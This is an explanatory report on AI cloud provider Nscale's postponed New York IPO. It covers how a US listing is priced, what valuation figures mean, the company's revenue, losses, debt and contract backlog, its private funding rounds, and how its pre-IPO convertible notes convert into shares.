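# Nscale's planned New York listing (NSCL): pricing, valuation and investor reception

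## Where the listing stands and how a US share sale is priced

Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out computing power for AI, has applied to list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. As of 6 December 2026, it has not set a price range or offering price, or sold any shares to the public. The shares have not begun trading, so the company has no market valuation. On 3 December, Bloomberg reported that Nscale had postponed its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, until 2027. A Chinese report, 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), gives the first quarter as the target and March as the most likely month, but says the date could still change, possibly to an earlier one.

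Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a Melbourne cryptocurrency mining firm. Its founder, Josh Payne, had once worked in coal mining, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. Crypto mining and AI hosting both need a lot of cheap electricity and space for rows of hot machines, which helps explain the change of business. The company has used its present name since May 2024. It is an AI cloud provider, or "neocloud" in the press, that sells the use of graphics chips, mostly Nvidia's, to customers including Microsoft, the AI developer Anthropic and the robot maker Figure AI. At the time of its public filing, it had about 25,000 of these chips deployed and five facilities running in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, as Deutscher reported in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (2026). It still has to build much of what it has agreed to deliver,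 including a large campus in West Virginia for Anthropic.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Bloomberg reports that Nscale is preparing a US IPO, possibly for September |
| 18 September | Nscale files its registration statement publicly |
| By 25 September | Nscale closes its pre-IPO round, a private financing led by the investment firm Third Point |
| 18–19 October | Press reports say investors are resisting the valuation Nscale wants |
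| 10 November | The Telegraph reports that executives are considering a delay |
| 12 November | Nscale amends its registration statement |
| 3 December | Bloomberg reports the postponement to 2027 |

By 3 February, Nscale had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan for its IPO but had not yet set a timetable, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say* (2026).

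Only three entries in the table are company actions: the September filing, the private financing and the November amendment. The others are press reports and deserve some caution. In *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026), Reuters relayed The Telegraph's story about a delay but noted that it could not immediately verify it. The December report later supported the story, though it also relies on unnamed people. By mid-October, Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026) already treated the listing as doubtful.

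Even so, Nscale updated its filing two days after The Telegraph's story, which it would have had little reason to do if it were about to drop the listing altogether. It also told investors in that update that it will need more capital, as Dina notes in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (2026). The evidence therefore seems to support calling the listing "postponed" but not "cancelled".

### The steps of a US offering

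US law lets a company begin the listing process in private by sending a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The statement, on Form S-1, contains the prospectus, which sets out the company's business, accounts and risks for potential shareholders. SEC staff send written comments on the draft, and the company responds with amended drafts.

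Nscale submitted its first confidential draft on 17 February 2026 and three amended drafts in May, June and August, as Rijo reports in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026). It filed publicly seven months after the first draft, which is slow compared with some other companies. The electric-aircraft maker Beta Technologies took about eleven weeks, from a first draft on 14 July 2025 to a public S-1 on 29 September, by the dates in its *SEC filings*. Part of the difference may come from Nscale's restructuring in early May, which made one English company, Nscale Limited, the owner of both the operating group and Arkon.

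The next step is the public S-1, which Nscale (2026) announced on 18 September. Nscale is an "emerging growth company", a legal class with lighter disclosure duties. Such a company must make its filing public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the formal round of meetings at which a company and its banks present the offering and collect orders. Nscale could therefore have begun its roadshow as early as 3 October.

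Rijo reports that the September document left blank the number of shares, the price range, the proceeds and the banks' fees. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) explains that a first S-1 usually omits the price and share count, which the company adds in a later amendment after sounding out investors. A price chosen in September could easily be wrong by the time the SEC finishes its review. Some small companies, however, name a price range when they first file.

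After the public filing, SEC staff continue to comment on the prospectus and the company continues to amend it. The staff check whether the prospectus tells investors what they need to know, not whether the shares are worth buying or fairly priced, so passing the review is no evidence of the shares' value. Nscale's amendment of 12 November was its first update since September, according to 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reports that it contained newer financial estimates but still no price range or number of shares. 24/7 Wall St. had wrongly told its readers in September that the next amendment would set Nscale's valuation.

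Nscale had reached this step when news of the postponement came. Its registration statement was public and had been amended once, but the price was still blank. The steps described below still lie ahead.

The price range is the lowest and highest price per share at which the company says it expects to sell. The company files it in an amendment with the number of shares on offer, giving the public the first official indication of what the company thinks it is worth. For example, Nuclea Energy offered 5.6 million shares at $8 to $10 each, according to Renaissance Capital's *Nuclear microreactor developer Nuclea Energy files for a $50 million US IPO* (2026). At the midpoint of $9, the sale would raise about $50 million and give the whole company a market value of $354 million. That implies roughly 39 million shares in all, of which the public would buy about one in seven.

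Valuing a company from its share price requires knowing how many shares there are. Nscale split each of its shares into 60 in May, which by itself cuts the share price to a sixtieth without changing the company's value.

The roadshow usually lasts a week or two. During that time, the banks build the order book, a record of how many shares each investor wants and the highest price they would pay. If investors ask for many more shares than are on offer, the company can price at the top of its range or above it. If they ask for too few, it can cut the price, sell fewer shares or cancel the sale.

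Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley would lead this work for Nscale, in a group of 22 banks in all by Rijo's breakdown or 23 by 24/7 Wall St.'s count. 24/7 Wall St. took the strength of the group as a sign that the company and its bankers expected solid demand from institutions. This is weak evidence, because banks sign on before anyone has placed an order, and there was still no order book eleven weeks after the filing.

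US rules allow a company to hold informal talks with large investors well before the roadshow, a practice known as "testing the waters". These talks are probably the source of the October press reports on what investors thought of the valuation. Naming a figure in such talks does not commit the investor to buy or the company to sell at that price, so the reported figures are evidence of opinion, not bids.

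When the order book closes, usually on the evening before trading starts, the company and its lead banks agree on the final price. The SEC declares the registration statement effective. The banks then buy the shares from the company at a small discount and sell them at the offering price to the investors they have chosen. The exchange also has to certify that it has approved the shares for listing. Andersen's *All SEC filings* dates the tax advisory firm's public S-1 to 19 September 2025, its amendments to 19 November and 8 December, and the exchange's certificate to 15 December.

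Andersen's last amendment and that certificate were only a week apart. The final steps go quickly, so if Nscale sells in March, its price range may not appear until a few weeks before, perhaps less. By then, Nscale will also need more recent accounts than the half-year figures in its September filing. The one remaining British formality is that Nscale Limited must convert from a private company into a public one, Nscale plc, before the offering closes.

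The last step is the first trade. Buyers and sellers send orders to the exchange, which opens the stock at a price where those orders match. That price can be well above or below the offering price, but the company's proceeds do not change, because it has already sold its shares to the banks. The company then has a market valuation, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence.

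### Why "a $35 billion IPO" does not mean raising $35 billion

Headlines have attached three very different sums to this listing. The smallest, $3 billion, is the offering size, or the money the share sale would bring in. It comes from a Bloomberg report of 21 August, and SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026) noted that Bloomberg's sources gave no target valuation. The largest, in The Next Web's headline about "a $51bn US IPO", is contracted revenue, which is what customers had agreed to pay over the life of their contracts, most of it for capacity Nscale had not yet built. The article itself explains this clearly.

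The figure of $35 billion is a valuation, the value put on all of the company's shares together. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* correctly describes it as the valuation that Nscale would reportedly seek. The Week's headline, *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026), and Reuters' phrase "$35 billion stock market listing" are less precise. *英国AI云服务商Nscale据报考虑推迟350亿美元IPO* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 界面, mistakenly calls $35 billion the planned size of the IPO.

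It is easy to see why it must be one. Finance people distinguish the pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the new cash comes in, from the post-money valuation, which includes that cash:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + money raised

A company that raised $35 billion at a post-money valuation of $35 billion would have a pre-money valuation of zero, so its existing owners would be giving up the entire business for nothing. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* compares Nscale's plan with the March 2025 listing of rival AI cloud provider CoreWeave, which raised about $1.5 billion, half the $3 billion Nscale is reportedly seeking.

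Companies routinely sell only a small stake when they list, so they raise much less than their valuation. Deep Fission, a nuclear reactor developer, planned to raise around $156 million at a valuation of about $1.66 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Deep Fission aims for USD1.66 billion valuation*. It would be selling about 9.4% of the company.

The share of the company that new investors get follows from the two numbers:

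share sold = money raised ÷ post-money valuation

Nscale's reported $3 billion share sale can be set against four post-money valuations. Press reports say the company was aiming for $35 billion. 东方财富网's report of the delay says management had hoped for more than $30 billion, while investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion.

| Post-money valuation | Pre-money valuation | Share of the company sold for $3 billion | Share left to existing owners |
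|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | $32 billion | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| $30 billion | $27 billion | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| $19 billion | $16 billion | 15.8% | 84.2% |
| $16 billion | $13 billion | 18.8% | 81.3% |

The cash raised is the same in every row, but the share of the company that Nscale's owners give up for it more than doubles from the top row to the bottom. If the owners instead refused to give up more than 8.6%, a valuation of $16 billion would bring in only about $1.4 billion.

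These are simplified illustrations. The reports do not specify whether the valuations under discussion were pre-money or post-money, which at these sizes makes a difference of a few percentage points at most. The calculations also assume that every share in the offering is new. If existing shareholders sold some of their shares too, the money from those would go to them, not to Nscale. Nscale has also issued notes that can convert into shares, so the original owners could end up with less than the last column shows.

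The $3 billion was a tentative upper figure from unnamed sources, and PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* repeated Bloomberg's caution that deliberations were ongoing. Nscale named no sum in September, as Deutscher noted on the day of the filing, and 金融界 found none in November either.

The proportion of the company sold also matters after the listing. Nscale expects its directors, executives and nearly all its other shareholders to sign lock-up agreements, which are promises not to sell for 180 days. If it lists in March, most of the shares traded until about September would be those sold in the offering. A market valuation in those months would value the whole company at a price set by trading in perhaps a tenth or a fifth of it.

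## What the registration statement discloses

Nscale's registration statement omits the price but includes the disclosures US law requires about its accounts, debts, largest contracts and main risks. The September filing has accounts through June, and the November amendment adds estimates through September. According to these figures, Nscale is growing very quickly from almost nothing and losing more than five dollars for every dollar of revenue. Its customers have signed contracts worth about 300 times all the revenue it has reported since the start of 2024, and nearly all of that value is for computing capacity that is not yet running.

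### Revenue and losses

Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, up from $10.4 million a year earlier. Its net loss rose from $368.9 million to $1.02 billion. Nscale attributes much of the revenue growth to chips in Portugal and Norway that began operating during those six months, according to EconoTimes.

The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* cites investor materials that put revenue at about $37 million in the first quarter and more than $100 million in the second. Nscale estimates revenue of $307.5 million for the nine months to September, which implies about $167 million in the third quarter. Revenue therefore nearly tripled in the second quarter, but growth slowed to about 60% in the third. Third-quarter revenue alone was still five times the total for 2025.

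Costs have grown faster than revenue. Rijo puts the direct cost of providing the service at $189.6 million for the first half, before depreciation (the gradual charge for ageing chips and buildings). That is $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, up from 75 cents a year earlier. Nscale spent another $51.3 million on product and technology. Some of the increase is probably due to timing, because a company like Nscale has to pay for space, power and staff at a new site before customers start paying for the chips there. Still, Nscale has yet to show that it can cover its direct costs at its present size, let alone the cost of its equipment.

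These costs account for only a small part of the $1.02 billion loss. The November estimates help explain the rest because they show the operating loss, which comes from running the business, separately from the net loss, which also includes everything else.

| Nine months to 30 September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $21.3 million | $307.5 million |
| Operating loss | $67.6 million | $837.5 million |
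| Other losses (net loss minus operating loss) | $365.7 million | $854.4 million |
| Net loss | $433.3 million | $1,691.9 million |

The third row would normally contain interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. It is larger than the operating loss in both years.

Interest can't account for much of the $854 million gap. Nscale owed $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million at the end of June 2026. Its debt rose to $5.5 billion by 30 September. Even if it had owed that amount throughout the third quarter at an annual rate of 10%, the interest would have been about $140 million. Leases could add to this, but not enough to fill the gap.

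The remainder most likely comes from revaluing instruments that give their holders a right to Nscale shares. Accounting rules often require a company to record such an instrument as a liability at its current value. If the company's shares become more valuable, so does the instrument, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has paid nothing.

If that is right, at most about $1 billion of the nine-month net loss was cash, and probably much less, because the operating loss also includes depreciation and any share-based pay.

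Nscale's net loss is a poor guide to how much cash it needs. When the company buys chips, it pays for them upfront but records the cost as depreciation over several years. A data centre company could therefore report a small loss and still run out of money.

The nine-month figures are less reliable than the annual ones. KPMG audited the accounts for 2024 and 2025 but has neither audited nor reviewed the nine-month estimates. Nscale had not finished closing its books for the quarter and warned that the final amounts could change materially.

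### Debt and the changed statement on cash

Nscale's debt grew fortyfold between the end of June and the end of September. The company held $3.58 billion in cash at the end of September, so its net debt was about $1.9 billion.

The pre-IPO round probably explains much of the increase. Nscale had closed $2.36 billion of that round in convertible notes by 25 September. Nscale (2026) also announced on 31 August that lenders had committed up to $1.85 billion for its site in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for its site in Madison, North Carolina. These are delayed-draw loans, so they become debt only as Nscale draws the money in stages during construction.

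Nvidia, which supplies Nscale's chips and also owns shares in it, was to invest another $1 billion on or around 16 November, through either convertible notes or non-voting shares. Notes would raise Nscale's total debt to about $6.5 billion, other things being equal, while shares would leave it unchanged.

Nvidia also supports about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations, according to 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, which draws on Bloomberg's reading of the September filing. The total debt figure may not include those leases.

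In September, Nscale said its cash would be enough for at least 12 months. By November it conceded that it would need additional financing for 2027, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weiteres Geld*. Dina quotes the company's wording: "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth." The date is more informative than the wording, since almost any company that is building heavily could write that sentence.

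The twelve months from the September filing end in September 2027. Both statements could be true if the money runs short only in the last months of 2027, or if the first statement covered a smaller building programme. A smaller programme seems more likely to me than a sudden deterioration in the business, but there is little evidence.

Dobler mentions Nscale's new need for money alongside its chip orders for Anthropic. Any orders placed after September would have increased the cost.

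Either way, Nscale now has to raise money in the same year it hopes to list. Investors will know this when they discuss the price, and it weakens the company's position if the sale is delayed again. Nscale says only that it plans to use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", including data centre projects. The $3 billion it reportedly hopes to raise would be at most a tenth of what the Anthropic campus still needs, which Dina puts at $30 billion or more.

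### How $51 billion became $103 billion

The contract figures in the press differ mainly because they come from different dates. Nscale calls its contracted revenue "total contract value". It gives one total for "active" contracts, which are already running, and another that adds contracts it has signed but not yet begun to serve.

| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Active share |
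|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6.0% |

The $51 billion backlog figure dates from early August, when *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026) reported it alongside 289,000 chips and 831 megawatts of capacity, which the industry measures by the electrical power data centres can use. By the end of the month, Nscale had 461,000 chips and 1.37 gigawatts active or under contract.

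Anthropic's contract accounts for $44.6 billion of the $52.4 billion increase and for 460 of the roughly 540 extra megawatts. The Next Web (2026) also attributes most of the rise to that deal. Part of the rest may come from Figure AI, which agreed to rent up to 100,000 chips the day before the Anthropic announcement. Nscale is taking a stake in Figure AI as part of that agreement.

A backlog of about $56.4 billion has also been reported. Backlog usually means revenue a company has yet to earn from signed contracts. Without Anthropic, the $103.4 billion total would be $58.8 billion, so the $56.4 billion figure looks like a count from before Anthropic signed. It could also reflect a stricter definition of a firm commitment.

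The Energy Mag gives an average contract length of 5.7 years. Spread evenly over that period, Nscale's $103.4 billion contract total is about $18.1 billion a year. The Next Web reports that Nscale has shown investors the same annual revenue figure, with adjusted earnings of around $13.6 billion, and calls both figures illustrative. The revenue figure therefore seems to be the contract total divided by the average term, which assumes that every site is built and every customer pays. At its third-quarter rate, Nscale's actual revenue is about $670 million a year.

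The active share in the table is the best available measure of how much Nscale has delivered. In November, $99.4 billion of the total was for services that had not started. Some of the buildings may be nearly ready, but Nscale must finish sites and install chips before it can collect most of that money.

Similarly, the roughly 25,000 chips that Nscale had deployed by September were 5.4% of the 461,000. Deutscher describes the 461,000 as additional to the chips in use, but the company's phrase "active and contracted" suggests that the figure includes them.

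Microsoft and Anthropic account for 85% of the September total. 李 gives about $43.8 billion for Microsoft, under several agreements that run as late as 2033, and about $44.6 billion for Anthropic. All other customers account for about $15 billion. Nscale's largest current customer provided 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% in 2025.

Such dependence is common among AI cloud providers. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Bloomberg estimated in March that Microsoft and Meta together made up about half the annual revenue of Nebius, another rival. Nscale is more exposed in one respect, because its largest contract depends on a campus it has yet to build.

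### The Anthropic contract

Anthropic agreed in August to rent computing power at Monarch, Nscale's campus in Mason County, West Virginia. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* describes a six-year deal for about 460 megawatts. The deal is worth up to about $44.6 billion, according to Nscale's filing, which the press rounded to $45 billion.

Aker, a Norwegian investment company and Nscale shareholder, had confirmed a contract of this size in a regulatory announcement before Nscale filed, as Data Centre Review notes in *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. The September filing named the customer, which Aker had not done.

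The contract would bring in about $7.4 billion a year if spread evenly over six years, eleven times Nscale's annualized third-quarter revenue. That money would come from a single building, which Data Centre Review describes as the first of three planned.

The terms put most of the risk of delay on Nscale. Anthropic takes the capacity in tranches, and under one of the agreements the service term for each tranche starts only when Anthropic accepts that tranche, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). The amount Nscale can collect depends on whether it delivers the capacity and keeps it available.

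If a tranche is six months late, its term and payments start later, so Nscale does not necessarily lose six months of the contract. But the company would still have to pay interest on whatever it had borrowed to build that tranche, with no income from it in the meantime.

Nscale could lose the contract over a longer delay. 李 reports that Nscale has to meet specified milestones and strict standards for continuous supply, and that Anthropic may be able to terminate if it fails. Nscale cannot reach the milestones without money for chips, buildings and power. When it filed in September, it had no binding commitments for the financing it considered necessary for the Anthropic contracts.

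Nscale closed the first part of its pre-IPO round a week later. EconoTimes points out that Nscale did not say in its announcement whether the money would cover those needs. Given the size of the gap, the money could cover only a small part of them.

The contract still has value despite this termination right. Anthropic presumably signed because it wants the computing power, and it would have to find 460 megawatts elsewhere if it terminated. But the $44.6 billion is what Nscale could receive if it performs, not money it is already owed, so a lender or shareholder valuing the contract has to estimate the chance that Nscale finishes on time.

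### Do the unbuilt data centres undercut the pitch?

The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls Nscale a "puny" newcomer among AI cloud providers, though it grants that the company has grown rapidly and that its contracts look promising at first sight. An earlier column, The Information's *Nscale Crashes the Big Leagues of Data Center Developers*, named Nscale the riskiest AI firm, a label it had previously given to CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank. The column is opinion, and a label reassigned so often is a weak measure of risk.

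Nscale's own disclosures give the criticism firmer support. In September, the company had five facilities running and 11 other projects under way. Four of the five facilities are colocation sites, where it shares the building with other organisations. It therefore has little experience of running large data centres of its own, and none on the scale of Monarch, which is to generate all its power on site.

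Nscale replies to critics partly by pointing to its "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers owe the agreed price whether or not they use the capacity. The company says these contracts give customers predictable prices and Nscale steady income for years. They protect Nscale if demand falls after a site opens, but they don't address the critics' worry that a site may never open, because customers' duty to pay depends on Nscale having capacity to deliver.

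Nscale's argument about power addresses the objection better. The company says long construction times and scarce large-scale electricity are the main limits on building AI data centres. It claims 10 gigawatts of potential power at sites that it owns or controls for the long term, together with power purchase agreements. Most of the 10 gigawatts comes from the Monarch campus. When Nscale (2026) announced the purchase of the campus's owner in March, it described a site of up to 2,250 acres with a state-certified microgrid, a local power system that could grow to more than 8 gigawatts.

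If power is the scarcest input, a company that has secured it should find the rest easier to obtain, but much of Nscale's power is still only potential. Nscale has contracts for about a seventh of the 10 gigawatts, and state certification allows a power system but does not provide the money to build it. The Anthropic contract uses less than 6% of Monarch's advertised potential, and Nscale has not yet secured the financing for even that.

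OpenAI withdrew in April from plans to develop sites with Nscale in Norway and Britain. Microsoft then took over the Norwegian project, and Google planned to replace OpenAI in the British one. At Monarch, Anthropic signed after Microsoft stepped away. Critics can fairly point out that large customers do leave, but Nscale found a substitute each time, which suggests that its sites were attractive in the 2026 market. It is much less clear whether Nscale could do so again in a weaker market.

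The strongest evidence in Nscale's favour is the rise in active contracts from $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion between the end of August and 12 November, because it reflects capacity that has gone into service rather than new signings. At that pace, however, Nscale would need about five more years to start the remaining $99.4 billion. The pace will be uneven because data centres open in large blocks, but it will have to increase greatly.

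Nscale warns that its close relationship with the chipmaker Nvidia does not remove the risk of late deliveries, and that Nvidia has no duty to provide "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day of the November amendment. Dina relays a report by The Information that investors and founders expect Nvidia to make fewer deals as a result, and that Nvidia's arrangements with Nscale depend on Nvidia maintaining its pace of investment.

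### Why these disclosures do not produce a price

A company and its directors can face legal claims over material misstatements in a registration statement. This makes the filing better evidence than an investor presentation or an unnamed source, at least for what Nscale owes, what it has earned and what its customers have signed. The risk of claims also gives the company good reason to list anything that might go wrong, so the risk warnings are extensive, and their length is a poor guide to how likely each risk is.

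Investors cannot price Nscale from its accounts alone, because they also have to judge its future. Spread over the average term of 5.7 years, the active contracts of $6.4 billion would bring in about $1.1 billion a year, and the full $105.8 billion would bring in about $18.6 billion a year. Two investors could therefore accept every number in the filing and still disagree by a factor of 16 about Nscale's future revenue. They could also disagree about its profit margins and borrowing costs.

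## What private investors paid

Two of Nscale's private share sales have a known or calculable price. Investors valued the company at roughly $3.1 billion in September 2025 and at $14.6 billion in March 2026. The pre-IPO round in September 2026 raised more money than either, but its investors bought notes that convert into shares at a price linked to the IPO, so they did not have to agree on a valuation.

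| Date | Transaction | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Series A | $155 million | Not reported |
| 25 September 2025 | Series B | $1.1 billion | About $3.1 billion, from Aker's stake |
| 1 October 2025 | Advance on the Series C | $433 million | None set |
| 9 March 2026 | Series C | $2 billion, including the advance | $14.6 billion |
| 25 September 2026 | Pre-IPO round | $2.36 billion, plus $1 billion promised | None set |

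### The Series B and Series C

Nscale (2025) gave no valuation when it announced the Series B, but the stake of the lead investor, Aker, makes it possible to work one out. According to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025), Aker put in $285 million for 9.3% of the company:

$285 million ÷ 0.093 = about $3.06 billion

This valuation is post-money if 9.3% was Aker's stake after the round, which is how companies usually state such figures. The pre-money valuation would then be about $1.96 billion.

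The calculation is approximate because Aker paid partly in land for a data centre. Aker and Nscale had to agree on the land's value, and overvaluing it by $10 million would add about $108 million to Nscale's implied valuation. Particle.news' *Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion Series B Led by Aker* reports that Aker's stake could rise to 12.2%. If Aker could get the larger stake without paying more, the implied valuation would fall to $2.3 billion.

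The price Nvidia paid is harder to establish. GMT Eight's *Nscale Rises Rapidly to Prominence in AI Infrastructure* (2025) reported a £500 million ($683 million) equity investment by Nvidia a few days before the Series B. Nscale then listed Nvidia among the Series B investors, without saying how much each had paid. If the whole £500 million was part of that round, Nvidia and Aker provided $968 million of the $1.1 billion, leaving only $132 million for the eight other investors Nscale named.

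Nvidia also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026) reports from the prospectus that the Series B warrants made Nvidia a holder of more than 5% of Nscale. An investor who gets warrants along with its shares is in effect paying less than the headline price for the shares. The warrants may also account for some of Nscale's large non-operating losses.

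A week after the Series B, Nscale raised another $433 million through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) (Nscale, 2025). A SAFE investor pays immediately and receives shares at the next priced round, often at a lower price than new investors pay. Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and the investment firm Blue Owl took part in the raise.

In January, Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Is Said to Eye $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026) reported that Nscale was in talks to raise about $2 billion. In March, Nscale announced that it had raised $2 billion, including the SAFE, so the new money was about $1.57 billion. The SAFE investors may have paid less per share than the $14.6 billion valuation implies.

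Nscale's announcement said that the Series C "values Nscale at $14.6 billion". It is unclear whether that is pre-money or post-money. Companies usually announce the larger, post-money number, which would make the pre-money valuation $12.6 billion and give the Series C investors 13.7% of the company. If $14.6 billion was the pre-money figure, the post-money valuation was $16.6 billion and the investors got 12.0%. An IPO at $16 billion would be above the Series C post-money valuation in the first case and below it in the second.

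On the post-money reading, Nscale's value rose about fourfold between the Series B and the Series C, excluding the new cash. The price per share probably rose by less, because Nscale also absorbed its Norwegian joint venture with Aker as part of the March deal. That made the company larger, and if Aker received shares for its half, the higher valuation was spread over more shares.

Investors valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, about 440 times its 2025 revenue of $33 million, so they were clearly paying for its contracts and sites. There is little reason for the valuation to have kept pace with the contract total since the end of 2025, because much of the added contract value depends on a campus that Nscale cannot yet pay for. Keeping pace would put the valuation at about $41 billion now.

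Aker led the Series B and co-led the Series C with the investment firm 8090 Industries. An existing shareholder that leads a new round wants a low price for the shares it is buying, but a high price increases the reported value of the shares it already owns. Aker was also exchanging its interest in the joint venture at about the same time, so the share price was only one part of its bargain with Nscale. 8090 Industries was not among the named Series B investors, so its agreement to the price is somewhat better evidence of Nscale's value than Aker's.

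### The Anyscale purchase

Nscale agreed in July to buy Anyscale, a San Francisco company with about 200 employees. Anyscale is behind Ray, widely used open-source software that spreads AI work over many computers. The Next Web attributes the reported price of about $1.65 billion to Bloomberg, not to either company. WDEZ reports that Nscale declined to disclose the financial terms and expected to complete the purchase in the second half of the year.

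If Nscale paid partly in shares, Anyscale's owners had to agree on what those shares were worth, and the agreed figure would be a private valuation of Nscale from July, four months after the Series C. The reports give neither the mix of cash and shares nor a share price. An all-share purchase would have given Anyscale's owners about 10% of the combined company at the Series C valuation, or about 5% at a valuation of $30 billion.

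The reported price for Anyscale was slightly more than all the new money Nscale raised in March, and Nscale needed cash for construction. Payment at least partly in shares therefore seems likely, but this is a guess. If so, part of any increase over $14.6 billion at the IPO would reflect the addition of Anyscale.

### Who provided the $3.36 billion

On 4 September, *Nscale seeks about $3.5 billion pre-IPO funding, source says* (Jayaprakash and Mehraj, 2026) reported that Nscale was in talks with potential investors. The plan was to raise up to $1.5 billion from convertible notes and about $2 billion from Nvidia, according to *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hedgeweek's *Third Point set to lead Nscale’s $1.5bn pre-IPO convertible funding* reported that Third Point, the New York hedge fund founded by Dan Loeb, was expected to lead the convertible note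 funding.

Three weeks later, Nscale (2026) announced that it had raised $3.36 billion, including Nvidia's outstanding $1 billion. 格隆汇's *AI云计算公司Nscale在IPO前通过可转换票据融资33.6亿美元* (2026) reports that Nscale received $2.36 billion at closing and that Nvidia promised the remaining $1 billion for mid-November. The $2.36 billion Nscale received in September was equal to about two-thirds of all the cash it held at the end of the month.

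Based on the September filing, Nvidia appeared to be providing less than a third of the round. In November, Dina relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had committed $2 billion, twice the amount first disclosed. If the report is correct, about $1 billion of the $2.36 billion received at closing also came from Nvidia.

| | Nvidia | All other investors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought, early September | About $2 billion | Up to $1.5 billion | Up to $3.5 billion |
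| Received at closing | About $1 billion | About $1.36 billion | $2.36 billion |
| Promised for November | $1 billion | None | $1 billion |
| Received and promised | About $2 billion | About $1.36 billion | $3.36 billion |

The $140 million shortfall therefore seems to have come entirely from investors other than Nvidia. It is small, and $1.5 billion was the most Nscale wanted from them, so the round was not a failure. These investors included Third Point, Apollo, Citadel, Hudson Bay Capital, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and 8090 Industries, according to *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Nvidia provided or promised about 60% of the money.

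杨 reports that Nscale signed the subscription agreement on 15 September and that the notes are unsecured. The reported date for Nvidia's last $1 billion, 16 November, does not depend on the IPO. Nscale may have included the option of shares instead of notes because it hoped to be listed by then. If so, notes became more likely once the listing slipped.

Whether the money arrived on time is unconfirmed. Huang resigned four days before it was due, but a signed agreement normally binds a company regardless of who runs it. If Nvidia did take shares in November, the two companies must have agreed on a price or a pricing formula, which would be more recent evidence of Nscale's value than the Series C.

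### How the notes turn into shares

Stanciuc reports that Nscale's notes convert into shares when the listing is complete. Most holders receive ordinary shares, and Nvidia receives non-voting shares. The conversion price is the IPO price minus a "double-digit" percentage discount. The discount is adjusted at valuations of up to $30 billion, and above that the conversion price stays the same.

Press accounts do not give the exact discount, the interest rate or the date by which Nscale must repay unconverted notes. They also leave unclear how the discount changes below $30 billion, and whether that figure is pre-money or post-money.

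The following example is hypothetical. It assumes a constant discount of 15%, no interest, and 1 billion Nscale shares before the notes convert and the company sells new ones. A valuation of $30 billion then means an IPO price of $30 a share. An investor with $100 million of notes would convert at:

$30 × (1 − 0.15) = $25.50 a share

The investor would receive $100 million ÷ $25.50, or about 3.92 million shares. At the IPO price they would be worth $117.6 million.

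| Valuation before new shares | IPO price | Conversion price | Shares for $100 million of notes | Value at the IPO price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | $16 | $13.60 | 7.35 million | $117.6 million |
| $19 billion | $19 | $16.15 | 6.19 million | $117.6 million |
| $30 billion | $30 | $25.50 | 3.92 million | $117.6 million |
| $35 billion | $35 | $25.50 | 3.92 million | $137.3 million |

The investor makes the same $17.6 million whether the IPO values Nscale at $16 billion or $30 billion, because the notes convert into more shares at a lower IPO price. The round is therefore weak evidence of Nscale's value. Third Point could have thought the company was worth $16 billion and still have found the notes attractive. The $30 billion is a term in the conversion formula, and nobody has paid a price based on it.

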